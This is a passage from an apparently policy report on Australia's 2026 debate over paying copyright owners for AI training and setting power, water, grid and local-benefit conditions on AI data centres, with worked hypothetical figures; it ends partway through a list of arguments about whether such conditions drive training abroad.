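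Individual claims would still be very small. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 150 million of the imaginary model's training text. Its proportional share of the US$168 million chip bill is a little over one US dollar. A court might value the novel much more highly, but few authors could afford to sue. Even a law that covered every foreign model would therefore need a way to collect money for many owners at once.

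## Paying creators while permitting training

Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, and the government has since been looking for a way to pay many copyright owners at once. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, Rowland objected that an exception would let developers use Australian works free and without permission, but said the government was consulting on other changes. According to LexBlog, the consultation paper had three alternatives: leave licensing to the market, create a compulsory licence like the one for schools and libraries, or have collecting societies license works for many owners and share out the fees.

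### How the dispute developed

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had proposed the exception. The law firm Thomson Geer (2025) describes the commission's first proposal as a fair dealing defence for text and data mining. By December 2025 the commission had become more cautious. The recording industry body ARIA (2025) welcomed its support for voluntary licensing. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, told the Prime Minister in a letter that the commission had recommended waiting three years before creating any exemption for AI.

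*AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported in July that developers had since proposed a fund for creators, and that Anthropic wanted to train legally in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the governing Labor Party was split over the question. In the July speech, Albanese seemed to side with the artists, promising them control even of "the price and value of their work".

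Two months later, independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government proposal titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes its two options. The first would let a developer train on any unprotected Australian material once it had signed enough deals with rights companies. The second would let collecting societies license whole fields, such as music, including works by people who had never joined. Under both, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on".

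In November, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) again reported two options, a minimum number of deals and, this time, a central fund that developers would pay into. The government may have changed its mind about collecting societies, or may be considering all three options.

The Joint Select Committee tabled its final report on 24 November. In recommendation 31, the committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get payment from companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that don't comply (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*). The recommendation does not explain how the payments would work. Taken literally, it excludes music and image generators and every model trained abroad. The committee also wants developers to disclose their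 training data.

The opposition Coalition supported the committee's call for a new way to pay artists, but the music industry remained against any change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). However, in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS, the collecting society for songwriters, welcomed one part of the report, the finding that creators must keep control of their work.

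As of early December 2026, Australia has no bill on any of this, so developers still need permission to train on copyrighted work. On 20 November a plaintiff firm, Shine Lawyers, began investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that this conflicts with a payment scheme, which would let developers train if they paid, because the class action would rest on the claim that they needed consent. A bill would have to settle whether paying into a new scheme also cancels claims over past copying.

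### How each option would work

Voluntary licensing needs no new law. A developer that wants to train on a newspaper's archive negotiates a price with the publisher. If the publisher refuses, the developer has to leave the archive out. Copyright owners can also let a collecting society negotiate for them, but the resulting licence covers only the society's members.

Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, wants the government either to make developers negotiate or to leave disputes to the courts. He led the work on the News Media Bargaining Code, which got A$1 billion for Australian media companies from Google and Meta. If the two sides failed to agree, the code allowed an arbitrator to choose between their final offers, and this threat was enough to produce deals.

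An extended collective licence starts with a similar negotiation, but the law extends the agreement to copyright owners who do not belong to the society that negotiated it. Nordic countries have used such licences since the 1960s, at first mainly for broadcasting. If a society representing most Australian songwriters agreed on a training licence with a developer, the licence would also cover a teenager who has put songs online and never heard of the society. The teenager could opt out or claim a share of the fee. The society has to find non-members to pay them, but it has little reason to look hard if its members receive the unclaimed fees.

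Under a statutory licence, parliament gives permission to copy works. Australian schools already use one. A teacher can copy a chapter of a novel without asking the novelist, who can't refuse but can collect a share of what the school system pays the Copyright Agency. If the school system and the agency disagree on the amount, the Copyright Tribunal can set it. India considered a statutory licence for AI training in 2026 but has not gone ahead after opposition from the American government, creators and the technology sector, according to the Digital Creators Coalition.

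One option in the leaked proposal is a licensing quota, which depends on a developer signing "enough" deals. Suppose the quota is 20 deals and 100 companies own large catalogues. The developer could sign with the 20 that ask for the least, then train on the unprotected works of the other 80 for free. Knowing this, each owner would have a reason to settle early for a low price. If only 22 companies qualified, they could hold out for much more. The size of the quota would therefore influence the price of every deal. The government would also need to set a minimum value per deal, or a developer could meet the quota with token payments.

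A central fund is simpler. Developers pay a charge, and a public body shares out the money under its own rules. The fund can also pay for losses that copyright doesn't cover. As Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* explains, copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so developers can extract patterns from songs and books without owing anything for those patterns. The French developer Mistral has called for a similar levy in Europe. In November, the think tank Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposed a collective payment mechanism tied to training and based partly on the EU's market-access law.

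Good Ancestors proposes a training permit that separates the developer's fee from payments to creators. A developer would pay the fee into general government revenue and respect opt-outs by Australian owners. A separate fund would pay creators on the model of the Public Lending Right, which compensates Australian authors and publishers for sales they lose when libraries lend their books. The Strategist argues that this avoids having to work out what a data set contains before paying anyone. But the separation also means that creators aren't guaranteed the proceeds, because a later government could keep collecting the fee and cut the fund.

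Of the options in the table, only voluntary licensing is available for AI training in Australia today.

| Option | Who consents | Who sets the price | Who receives the money | If an owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Each owner, or a society for its members | The two sides | Owners who sign | The developer leaves the work out |
| Extended collective licence | A society, for members and non-members | The society and the developer | Members, and non-members it can find | The owner can opt out |
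| Statutory licence | Parliament | The two sides, or a tribunal | Owners, usually through a society | The developer can copy anyway, but pays |
| Licensing quota | Only owners who sign deals | The two sides in each deal | Owners who sign | The developer can copy for nothing unless the owner has protected the work |
| Central fund | Parliament | Parliament or the government | Whoever the fund's rules include | Depends on the opt-out, still unsettled |
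| Permit with a separate fund | The government | The government | Whoever the fund's rules include | Australian owners can opt out |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In its September submission to the parliamentary inquiry, Anthropic acknowledged that the government had ruled out an exception and instead suggested "a narrow form of conditional approval" for training. It was "open to considering" requirements to invest or to support Australian creators, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for ‘conditional’ AI training approval* (2026). That wording would fit the permit, the central fund and perhaps the quota, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to any amount.

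OpenAI's submission was less specific about conditions. The company asked for "a balanced copyright framework" that lets models learn from publicly available information while giving rights holders opportunities to work with developers. This is closer to an ordinary copyright exception, since "opportunities" could mean deals that developers can decline. Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replied to OpenAI's public comments by inviting developers to say what they need, adding that "we'll negotiate a price".

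The developers' strongest argument is that licences can't cover all the works they train on. The Strategist argues that a company could sign every licence available in Australia and still face lawsuits from owners it couldn't identify or reach, because training uses works from around the world. It also says a model trained only on works that are easy to license would fall behind the leading models. A central fund or permit would remove the risk of those lawsuits in Australia. An extended collective licence would remove less of it, because an Australian collecting society can hardly claim to represent bloggers in other countries.

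### What a creator might receive

In a hypothetical case, developers spend A$5 billion a year on training in Australia and pay a 1% charge on that spending. The charge raises A$50 million a year. If 50,000 creators share it equally, each receives A$1,000 a year, about 6% of the A$18,000 that Australian writers earn from their work on average.

The number of claimants could easily be higher. APRA AMCOS alone represents 124,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, according to CISAC's *Tech giants delaying AI innovation, says music industry*. If the money went only to them, each would receive about A$400, and novelists, painters and journalists would receive nothing.

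Payment could instead depend on how much of each creator's work is used in training. Suppose developers train the imaginary model described earlier on 20 trillion tokens, and 2% of them come from Australian works. The data include one book by a novelist, which is 130,000 tokens long, and a million 1,000-word articles from a newspaper, which total 1.3 billion tokens.

| How the fund divides A$50 million | The novelist | The newspaper |
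|---|---|---|
| Equally among 50,000 claimants | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| By tokens, among Australian works only | A$16 | A$162,500 |
| By tokens, among all works in the data | A$0.33 | A$3,250 |

Paying by token count values a page of a prize-winning novel the same as a page of football results. A fund could give more weight to works that improve the model or influence its answers, but nobody can yet measure that reliably for a single book. Equal shares are cheap to administer and help people on low incomes, but they pay someone with one poem in the training data as much as a novelist with ten books. Payments under the Public Lending Right are easier to calculate because libraries can count the books on their shelves.

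Anthropic's American settlement paid about US$3,000 a book, or roughly A$4,300. To pay 50,000 creators that much in one year, the charge would have to be 4.3%. At 1%, each creator's equal share would total more than that by the fifth year, if developers kept spending. The comparison makes the settlement look too generous in some ways, because it was a single payment for pirated copies, and lawyers and publishers take part of it. Still, it suggests that a creator with a strong legal claim can get far more from a court case than from a small levy.

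Publishers and record labels may also receive the money in place of authors. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes a paper on this problem in the EU, where licence fees go to whoever holds the rights. The paper examines levies, as well as residual rights, which would let authors claim payment even after selling their copyright. An Australian law could similarly reserve a fixed share for the people who made the works. The same problem can arise in voluntary licensing, since a publisher can sell a newspaper's archive for training without paying its freelance writers, depending on their contracts.

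### Control over the work

Creators' groups object most strongly to losing the power to refuse. In October an international group of rights holders complained to Albanese that the options would let developers take content without permission by default. Their letter, published by the American publishers' association News/Media Alliance (2026), calls the options a data mining exception "in all but name".

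Only voluntary licensing meets Albanese's own standard, which includes control of price. A songwriter outside the society can opt out of an extended collective licence but can't negotiate its terms. Under a statutory licence, the songwriter can't stop developers from using the song and can influence the price only indirectly, through the society or the tribunal. The quota and the permit let owners opt out but give them no say in the price. The central fund gives them no control unless the law adds an opt-out.

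Supporters of these schemes can fairly reply that most creators have little control over training abroad, and that an opt-out in Queensland would at least apply to one training site. The right to negotiate with Google is of little use to an unknown songwriter if Google never contacts them. The Strategist similarly argues that a permit would give creators more control than they are on track to get through direct negotiation.

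If "digitally protect" means using robots.txt, an opt-out will miss copies on other people's websites. In their letter, the rights holders call such instructions unworkable and registries burdensome. A registry could work better than robots.txt if developers had to compare their data with recordings and texts supplied by owners, since software can recognise copies of a song wherever they appear. Developers would bear most of the cost. Owners also have to opt out before the training run, because a developer can't simply remove one song from finished weights.

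### The three-step test

The Digital Creators Coalition argues that the Australian proposals would breach several treaties. Most of the treaties it lists contain some form of the three-step test, which limits the exceptions a country can make to copyright. The version for copying is in Article 9 of the Berne Convention, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, applies a similar test more widely. An exception has to pass every step:

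1. It covers only certain special cases.
2. It does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, meaning the ways in which owners ordinarily earn money from it.
3. It does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

In 2000, a WTO panel applied the test to an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The law failed the first step because it covered most American bars and restaurants, too many to be a special case. It failed the second because songwriters normally earn money from such places, and the third because they could lose too much income.

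Voluntary licences raise no problem under the test, because the owner has agreed. An extended collective licence can usually be defended as managing owners' rights rather than taking them away, because owners can opt out. This argument is weaker for a foreign owner who has never heard of the Australian collecting society. The Berne Convention also forbids countries from making foreign authors complete formalities to enjoy their rights, and an owner could argue that having to register in Canberra to keep a work out of training is one.

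A statutory licence for training is more open to challenge under the Berne three-step test. The first step requires a narrow case, and commercial training on every kind of work is hardly that, although a law could limit the licence to, say, works whose owners can't be traced. The second step is a problem if owners already sell training licences, or soon will, because the statutory licence would compete directly with those sales. Payment helps mainly at the third step, because the countries that drafted the Berne rule in 1967 accepted that fair payment can make some harm to owners reasonable. A quota is weaker than a statutory licence at this step, since owners outside the deals receive nothing. The permit has the same weakness if its fund leaves them out, and so does the central fund.

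Defenders of an Australian scheme can point to Japan, Singapore and the EU, which have enacted exceptions that require no payment. A scheme that pays owners should be easier to defend than a free exception. However, no WTO panel has ruled on any of those laws, so the fact that they remain in force doesn't prove that they comply with WTO rules. Only governments can bring WTO cases, not authors. After losing a case in 2000, the United States paid US$3.3 million in compensation to European songwriters for three years and kept the disputed law.

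A more immediate difficulty is national treatment, the rule that a country must give foreign owners the same copyright protection as its own. The coalition says a fund only for Australians would break this rule in the Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement. The Public Lending Right can exclude foreigners because it compensates for library lending, over which Australian copyright law gives owners no exclusive right. Owners do have an exclusive right over copying, so a fund that replaced their right to stop it would be harder to reserve for Australians, as would the permit's opt-out. In the example above, paying foreign owners on equal terms cuts the novelist's share from A$16 to 33 cents.

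The government could keep the fund legally separate and call it cultural support, which countries may reserve for their own citizens. This is probably the best argument for the permit's two-part design. But separating the fund also makes the permit look more like an unpaid exception, since the foreign owners whose works developers copy would get neither money nor an opt-out.

Australasian Lawyer reports that Sims also warned of a challenge under the Australian constitution, which lets the federal parliament acquire property only "on just terms". Copyright is property, and overseas owners could argue that the new law takes part of it. The government would have a good defence for a statutory licence under which a tribunal sets fair payment, but no obvious defence for a quota that leaves some owners unpaid.

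### Is there a market to protect?

The third objection is that if developers can get works through a public scheme, they will stop paying for private licences. This depends partly on whether such licences exist, and many do. IT Brief Australia lists agreements between Google and the news agency AAP, between OpenAI and both The Guardian and News Corp, and between Getty Images and the Australian design company Canva. The three largest record companies have also made arrangements with AI platforms. These deals show that developers and owners can reach agreements, although some are for showing news in answers or building products and do not necessarily cover training a frontier model.

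There is much less evidence for training in Australia. APRA AMCOS told the parliamentary inquiry that not one major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in the country in four years. It blames the developers' refusal to engage. The lack of requests also suggests that developers see little reason to buy an Australian licence while they can train abroad, or while the government might soon offer them a cheaper option. News of the September proposal probably gave them more reason to wait.

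Open Future argues that even a well-functioning market can't cover most of the content used in training, because licensing takes place between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. Sims replies that supermarkets and Spotify routinely deal with far more suppliers than AI companies are willing to. But a supermarket doesn't need to buy from every farmer, and it knows who its suppliers are. Spotify is a better comparison, but in the United States it relies on a compulsory licence to copy songwriters' works. Congress overhauled that licence in 2018 because streaming services could not find the owners of many songs. Spotify negotiates with record companies for the recordings, so private deals and a compulsory licence can coexist.

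A scheme does most harm to the licensing market where both cover the same uses. A statutory licence tends to cap prices, since no developer would pay a publisher more than the tribunal's rate for the same use. A quota encourages deals until the developer reaches it and then removes the need for more. The permit would preserve some demand because it would not let developers get around paywalls. The Strategist expects deals like those with HarperCollins and the Associated Press to continue. The Guardian has no general paywall, so it would have to opt out to keep selling training rights for its Australian journalism. Under a central fund with no opt-out, it could sell developers only services such as fast delivery or well-organised archives.

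An extended collective licence does the least damage among the options that require new law, provided that large owners can easily leave it and sell licences directly. It could be limited to fields where a society already represents most of the creators, and to owners who have no direct deal. Music comes close to meeting those conditions in Australia, and books may too. No society represents most of the people who write blog posts and computer code, which make up a large part of what a frontier developer copies. For that material the government would still have to choose between requiring permission that developers can't realistically obtain and creating a statutory licence that risks failing the three-step test.

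## Investment terms: power, water, approvals and local benefit

Besides certainty about copyright, a government can offer an AI developer faster approvals, electricity, land or money. In exchange, it can ask the developer to pay for new wind farms, save water, train apprentices or share its chips with universities. Corrs describes the Australian plan as offering "streamlined approvals in exchange for mandatory sustainability conditions".

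### What a government can offer

| Offer | What the developer gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approval | Earlier use of expensive chips | Residents, who may have less time to object |
| Grid access | A place ahead of other large users | Factories and housing projects that wait longer |
| Land | A site close to power lines and water | The public owner, which gives up other uses |
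| Tax relief | Lower costs for as long as it lasts | Other taxpayers |
| Public purchase of compute | A guaranteed customer | Taxpayers, who get computing time in return |
| Legal certainty | Fewer lawsuits and easier borrowing | Anyone who loses a right to sue |

Speed is probably worth the most. The hypothetical training run described earlier needed 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips. At that ratio, a 1-gigawatt site running at 80% capacity could power about 530,000 chips. At US$2 per chip-hour, those chips cost about US$180 million a week, so a developer whose chips are waiting for a building gains roughly that much from every week that officials save.

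*Built to scale*, an article by the law firm Allens, takes a similar view of Australia: "Capital is available. Certainty of delivery is not." Law firms earn fees from these projects, but Austrade's promise of faster approvals suggests that the federal government agrees.

A government can't take back a fast approval once the site is open, so it can enforce conditions for decades only if it controls something the site needs every day, such as electricity. Clayton Utz expects Australia to make compliance a precondition of the agreements that connect sites to the transmission network. The transmission company in New South Wales already applies several of the proposed obligations this way.

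### The proposed requirements

The requirements for large data centres began as the Australian Government's non-binding *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). PM&C's September paper proposes mandatory requirements on much the same subjects.

According to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), the standards would apply to commercial data centres of 30 megawatts or more. The government has not yet settled this threshold. The site in the imaginary training run would be five times that size, as would many data centres that are not used to train AI.

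### The net generator rule

*Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Albanese as wanting large data centres "to be net-generators, not net-users". An operator would have to add at least as much energy to the grid as its site takes out. It could do this by signing a long contract to buy the output of a planned wind farm, without owning the farm itself. The contract would help the builder borrow the money.

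For a 1-gigawatt site at 80% load, the sums are:

Use: 1 GW × 0.80 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.0 TWh a year

Wind needed: 7.0 TWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.35) ≈ 2.3 GW

The 0.35 is the wind farms' average output as a share of what they could produce in a constant strong wind. The site would need about 380 turbines of 6 megawatts each. If 5% of the power were lost in transmission, it would need 2.4 gigawatts of wind capacity. The campus near Brisbane, at its full 2.16 gigawatts and the same load, would need about 4.9 gigawatts.

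The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the electricity market, has proposed a way to enforce this. Under its July advice to energy ministers, *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), a site would each year hand over one certificate, representing a megawatt-hour of renewable power, for every megawatt-hour it had used. The 1-gigawatt site would need seven million certificates a year.

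The certificates would have to come from new generators. Otherwise a site could buy the output of an existing wind farm, whose previous customers would then use more coal and gas power. Because a wind farm can take longer to build than a data centre, the AEMC would consider letting sites use certificates from existing generators for a time or make up a shortfall in a later year.

It suggests a penalty of perhaps double the market price for each missing certificate. If certificates cost A$20, the site would spend A$140 million a year on them, and a 10% shortfall would cost A$28 million in penalties. The annual certificate bill is only a little more than half the cost of the site's chips for one week, so a developer in a hurry could open early and pay the penalty.

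Stanciuc says the Australian rule demands more of large operators than rules in Europe or the United States do. Germany's rule comes close, however. According to the AEMC, German data centres must get half their power from unsubsidised renewable sources, and all of it from 2027. Ireland requires new large sites to reach 80% within six years.

The Australian rule may also have large exceptions. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed the renewable requirement when energy ministers met in July. In late August the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, said there would be "no carve-outs", but that a state-owned electricity company could apply to use another source if it claimed that source was cheaper. Reid, Solia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* that states could rely on existing generation, including fossil fuels. Hannam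 (2026) reported in *Massive loophole* that the September consultation paper raised more doubts about the commitment to wind and solar.

If an existing coal power station could satisfy the rule by running for longer, a data centre could count as a "net generator" without anyone building new generation. This matters most in Queensland, which has state-owned generators and the largest AI site planned so far. The AEMC also recommends applying the certificate duty only to sites that connect after the law starts. The Brisbane campus is due to open in 2027, the year of the planned legislation, so its first buildings might connect early enough to avoid the duty. Its builder expects to buy renewable power anyway.

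### A year's balance and an hour's supply

A site can match its annual power use with renewable generation and still depend on coal or gas for much of the time. Suppose the 1-gigawatt site draws a steady 0.8 gigawatts, or 19.2 gigawatt-hours a day. Its wind farms produce 1.6 gigawatts for twelve windy hours and nothing for the next twelve. They produce as much as the site uses that day but supply it for only twelve hours. Their surplus replaces other generators' power during those hours, and other generators have to supply the site for the rest of the day.

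Hourly matching would count only the 9.6 gigawatt-hours that the site used while the wind was blowing. The operator could cover the rest by storing surplus wind power. A large battery that delivers 0.8 gigawatts for four hours holds 3.2 gigawatt-hours, so the site would need three, ignoring losses. Three days without wind would require eighteen batteries. Batteries are reasonable for an evening, but for a long calm spell the operator would probably need gas, hydroelectric power or permission to switch off.

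As a compromise, the AEMC proposes dividing the day into periods, such as peak and off-peak, and requiring certificates from each. If the peak lasted four hours, about a sixth of the site's certificates would have to come from power generated then. Solar farms produce little in the evening, so peak certificates would cost more and encourage companies to build wind farms and batteries. But the site would still balance its certificates against its power use only once a year, so power from a windy evening in July could cover a still one in June.

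A separate duty would cover still evenings, when wind and solar generate little power. Operators would have to show that they had contracts for enough "firm" capacity, meaning power available when needed. Batteries, pumped hydro and gas turbines would all count, and so could an agreement to use less power. Operators that failed to show this would face fines, and their sites would lose power early in a shortage. Hannam (2026), in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*, reported in October that Bowen had proposed market rules along these lines.

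Being switched off is a more serious threat than the certificate penalty, especially for inference, where a bank's customers, for example, notice within seconds if the model answering them stops. A training site is easier for the grid to accommodate in this respect than an inference site of the same size, because a training run can save its progress and continue later. The AEMC names AI training as one of the few data centre workloads that operators can shift. A four-hour evening pause at the 1-gigawatt site would waste about US$4.3 million of chip time. Ten such pauses a year would cost US$43 million, which may well be cheaper than the batteries needed to avoid them.

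Texas already requires new data centres of 75 megawatts or more to cut their electricity use or switch to backup power when the grid is under strain. A large site that disconnects suddenly can also destabilise the grid, so the Australian Energy Market Commission has proposed standards that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

### Who pays for the grid

A data centre's operator can pay for the line to the nearest substation because the data centre is its one obvious user. The cost of upgrades further away is harder to divide, because a stronger transmission line also serves towns and factories. AEMC's *Data centres bring clean firm energy be flexible and pay their way* (2026) says Bowen has asked for two rule changes so that data centres pay for the network upgrades their connections trigger. New South Wales introduced a bill in August for the same purpose.

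PM&C's phrase is "no net costs", and a new site can add to a network's total costs while lowering the average price customers pay for it. Suppose a network costs A$10 billion a year and carries 200 terawatt-hours, so customers pay an average of A$50 a megawatt-hour. The new site adds 7 terawatt-hours. If the upgrades cost A$200 million a year, the average falls to about A$49.30, because the site shares the cost of existing lines. If they cost A$500 million, it rises to about A$50.70. Below the break-even point of A$350 million, households would benefit even if nobody charged the site separately for the upgrades.

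That calculation works only while the site keeps buying power. A network company may recover the cost of a line over 40 years, but a developer might leave after a 15-year lease, and other customers would pay the rest. A bond or minimum annual payment would protect them. The site could also raise the wholesale price of electricity if it opened before its wind farms, and paying for its own power line would not prevent this. For households, the duty to contract for new firm capacity may therefore matter as much as the rules on network charges.

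### Water and neighbours

Operators would have to use little water and pay for any extra pipes or treatment plants their sites need. Under the March expectations, they should also use recycled or other non-drinking water where possible and report how much they use. If the 1-gigawatt site evaporated one litre for every kilowatt-hour, it would use 7 billion litres a year, the same as 35,000 households using 200,000 litres each.

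The operator could avoid most of this water use with sealed cooling systems, which usually need more electricity. If they raised the site's power use by 5%, the site would need another 0.35 terawatt-hours a year and about 0.11 gigawatts more wind capacity. That's a good trade in a dry inland region but perhaps not beside a plant with plenty of treated wastewater. A single national limit on water use would prevent operators from making that choice, so the limit should probably vary with local supply.

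PM&C wants operators to "engage meaningfully" with communities and councils. As an example of what happens when they don't, Charlton cites Lane Cove West, a Sydney suburb where data centres have been built beside homes and a school, and where the council has considered a moratorium. He says local opposition in the United States has blocked an estimated US$18 billion of projects and delayed another US$46 billion. He argues that conditions make investment last because, without them, residents will stop it.

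Consultation alone does not give residents a share of the benefits. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that state and federal governments are considering whether to make operators contribute money to the places where they build. A charge of A$1 per megawatt-hour would raise A$7 million a year from the 1-gigawatt site, which is a lot for a small rural council but would add very little to the developer's costs.

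### Who could refuse a project

The national standards would add to state planning rules. On 26 August National Cabinet agreed that the Commonwealth's law should complement state approvals, and Clayton Utz concludes that developers will have to satisfy both. A state could therefore refuse a site that met every national standard, for example because it was too close to homes.

The approval route depends on the state. Gilbert + Tobin say New South Wales treats large data centres as "state significant development", Victoria usually sends major proposals to a minister, and South Australia uses its essential infrastructure process. These routes can take the final decision away from the local council, so a council's moratorium may not stop a very large project.

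Other bodies can also block a project. Federal authorities can refuse one that would do unacceptable damage to a threatened species, for example. The Treasurer can reject a foreign investment on national interest grounds, and Gilbert + Tobin cite a report that the government may add its data centre expectations to that review. The network company can decline to connect a site that fails its technical standards, and a shortage of grid capacity can stop a project even if every government supports it.

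This makes the federal promise of faster approval harder to keep. If a federal official checks a site's water plan and a state official then repeats the check, the national standard adds a step. The standard would save time only if the states accepted the federal check or asked for the same documents. The Commonwealth can't easily make the states do either, because planning is mainly a state matter and the electricity market runs on laws that the participating states and the Australian Capital Territory adopted together.

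New South Wales has proposed a data centre framework that offers more efficient assessment and clearer requirements but adds costs and legal obligations, according to Mallesons' *Another big day for data centres…in NSW* (2026). Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper* (2026) says the state may also make developers compete for scarce connection capacity. The state could then choose the projects that offer the most. A frontier developer could outbid almost anyone on price alone, so the state would also need to score bids on factors such as water use and willingness to reduce power use on hot evenings.

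### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain started with incentives, announcing in January 2025 zones with better access to power and streamlined planning, beginning with a pilot at Culham in Oxfordshire. The government also said it would look for a private partner for a 100-megawatt data centre that could grow to 500 megawatts, according to the parliamentary record in Parallel Parliament (2025). In a later policy paper, the UK Government identifies slow planning and delays in getting power as the biggest barriers and promises lower running costs.

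Developers in an AI growth zone still have to apply for planning permission through the ordinary planning system, as Burges Salmon's *Data centres AI growth zones in planning* explains. CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* describes the help the government offers around the application: expert advice and funding for local planners, protection of the land from conflicting development, and changes that would make it easier for a minister to take over a decision.

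The evidence so far covers the process more than its results. In December 2025, eleven months after announcing the pilot, the government was still consulting on changes to national planning policy. The 500 megawatts at Culham was a plan and won't count as a result until machines are running there. The delay suggests that setting up a fast route is itself slow, but it doesn't prove that zones fail, since any large data centre takes years to build.

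The British offer is also more generous in one way, because it mainly removes obstacles, whereas Australia wants developers to pay for new power generation. Britain's approach may attract projects sooner, but it leaves the country with less to enforce if a zone fills with data centres that employ few people and take power that nearby factories could have used.

### Jobs, tax and imported equipment

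Building a data centre takes far more people than running one. Auditors for the legislature of Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, reported in 2024 that a typical building there needed about 1,500 workers at peak construction but only about 50 once it was open. A 1-gigawatt campus would contain several such buildings and might employ a few hundred people permanently. Pinsent Masons says Albanese wants data centres to create more jobs beyond construction, and that the government may include ongoing employment commitments in its approvals.

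Even the construction jobs are only partly a gain, because an electrician who wires a data centre in Queensland isn't wiring houses that year. Training new electricians would offset this, so the proposed skills requirement is useful, and compliance would be easy to check if the requirement specified a number of apprentices. The bill would have to set that number early, because most of the training places exist only during construction.

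Much of the capital goes abroad. If a site cost A$60 billion and two-thirds of that paid for imported chips and servers, at most A$20 billion would be spent in Australia. The developer would also have to replace the chips every few years, so imports would continue long after construction ended.

Tax revenue depends on how the developer organises its business. A training site has no customers, so the developer's Australian subsidiary might charge its American parent the site's costs plus a fee. If the site cost A$3 billion a year to run and the fee was 8%, the subsidiary would make A$240 million in profit and pay A$72 million in company tax at 30%. The much larger profits from selling the model would mostly be made outside Australia. A government that gave the site a tax holiday would therefore give up most of the limited company tax it could expect.

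### Computing for local researchers

PM&C has not said how much companies that train AI would have to invest in local skills and research. Under the more detailed March expectations, large computing providers should base engineers and researchers in Australia, buy from local suppliers, and give start-ups, researchers and charities access to computing "on favourable terms".

Even a small share of a frontier site's chips would give a university a lot of computing power. One per cent of the chips at the 1-gigawatt site is about 5,300, which would cost around US$93 million a year to rent at US$2 per chip per hour. That is more than four times the total the government pledged for its AI Safety Institute. But "favourable terms" could mean free use or a 5% discount, and no Australian law yet requires either.

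Security makes this condition harder to meet, because a site that limits outgoing traffic to protect unreleased weights can't let hundreds of students log in to the same machines. The developer could keep a separate set of chips for them, or pay for time at another data centre. A law that specified a number of chip-hours a year, wherever the chips were, would give researchers the same benefit without giving them access to the training network.

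### Announced money and money spent

PV Tech's *Australia's data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* (2026) reports that the federal government values the country's data centre pipeline at A$150 billion. A pipeline includes projects that have no approval, grid connection or finance yet. The March expectations refer to "non-genuine" proposals that slow the approval process, so some of the projects in the pipeline will never be built. By comparison, Australia attracted A$10 billion of data centre investment in 2024.

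Adding up investment announcements can also count the same money twice. Gilbert + Tobin describe Anthropic's reported US$15 billion plan as a purchase of capacity from Australian data centres. If a builder announces a A$10 billion campus and an AI developer announces A$12 billion in rent for it, the announcements total A$22 billion, although the rent repays the builder. Megawatts in operation, wages paid and contracts with local suppliers are better measures than announced totals, and a government could make any incentive depend on them.

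It is harder to find out whether a project would have come anyway. The American economist Timothy Bartik estimated in 2018 that typical business incentives change the location decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. But Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data centre investment by companies that used the state's sales tax exemption would not have come without it. Equipment makes up most of a data centre's cost, so a tax on it matters more than it would for most businesses, and a company can easily choose another American state with the same exemption.

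The cost of an incentive per extra project depends heavily on how many projects came because of it. Suppose a government gives ten projects A$100 million each. If nine came because of the money, the government paid about A$111 million for each extra project. If only two did, it paid A$500 million for each.

Anthropic signed a lease near Brisbane before parliament had passed the AI standards and their promise of faster approvals. This is some evidence that developers would come to Australia without such incentives, although the company may have expected favourable rules later, and a training site could still depend on them. Faster approvals and grid connections are a safer offer than cash because they cost the public much less if the developer would have come anyway.

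## Do conditions drive training elsewhere?

Opponents of national conditions argue that developers will avoid any country that sets them. Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, made a version of this argument to the BBC on 6 December 2026. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), he opposed a legal duty of independent testing before release and said no single country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his view that the risks would not disappear just because Britain had passed a law. Less than three weeks earlier, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had listed ten gaps in British law, argued almost the opposite. It thinks safeguards support growth because AI will not spread through the economy unless people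 trust it.

The case against national conditions has four premises:

1. Developers can move training to another country.
2. Conditions cost enough to change their choice of site.
3. One country has too little leverage to make developers comply.
4. A developer may withhold its newest models from a country whose rules it dislikes.

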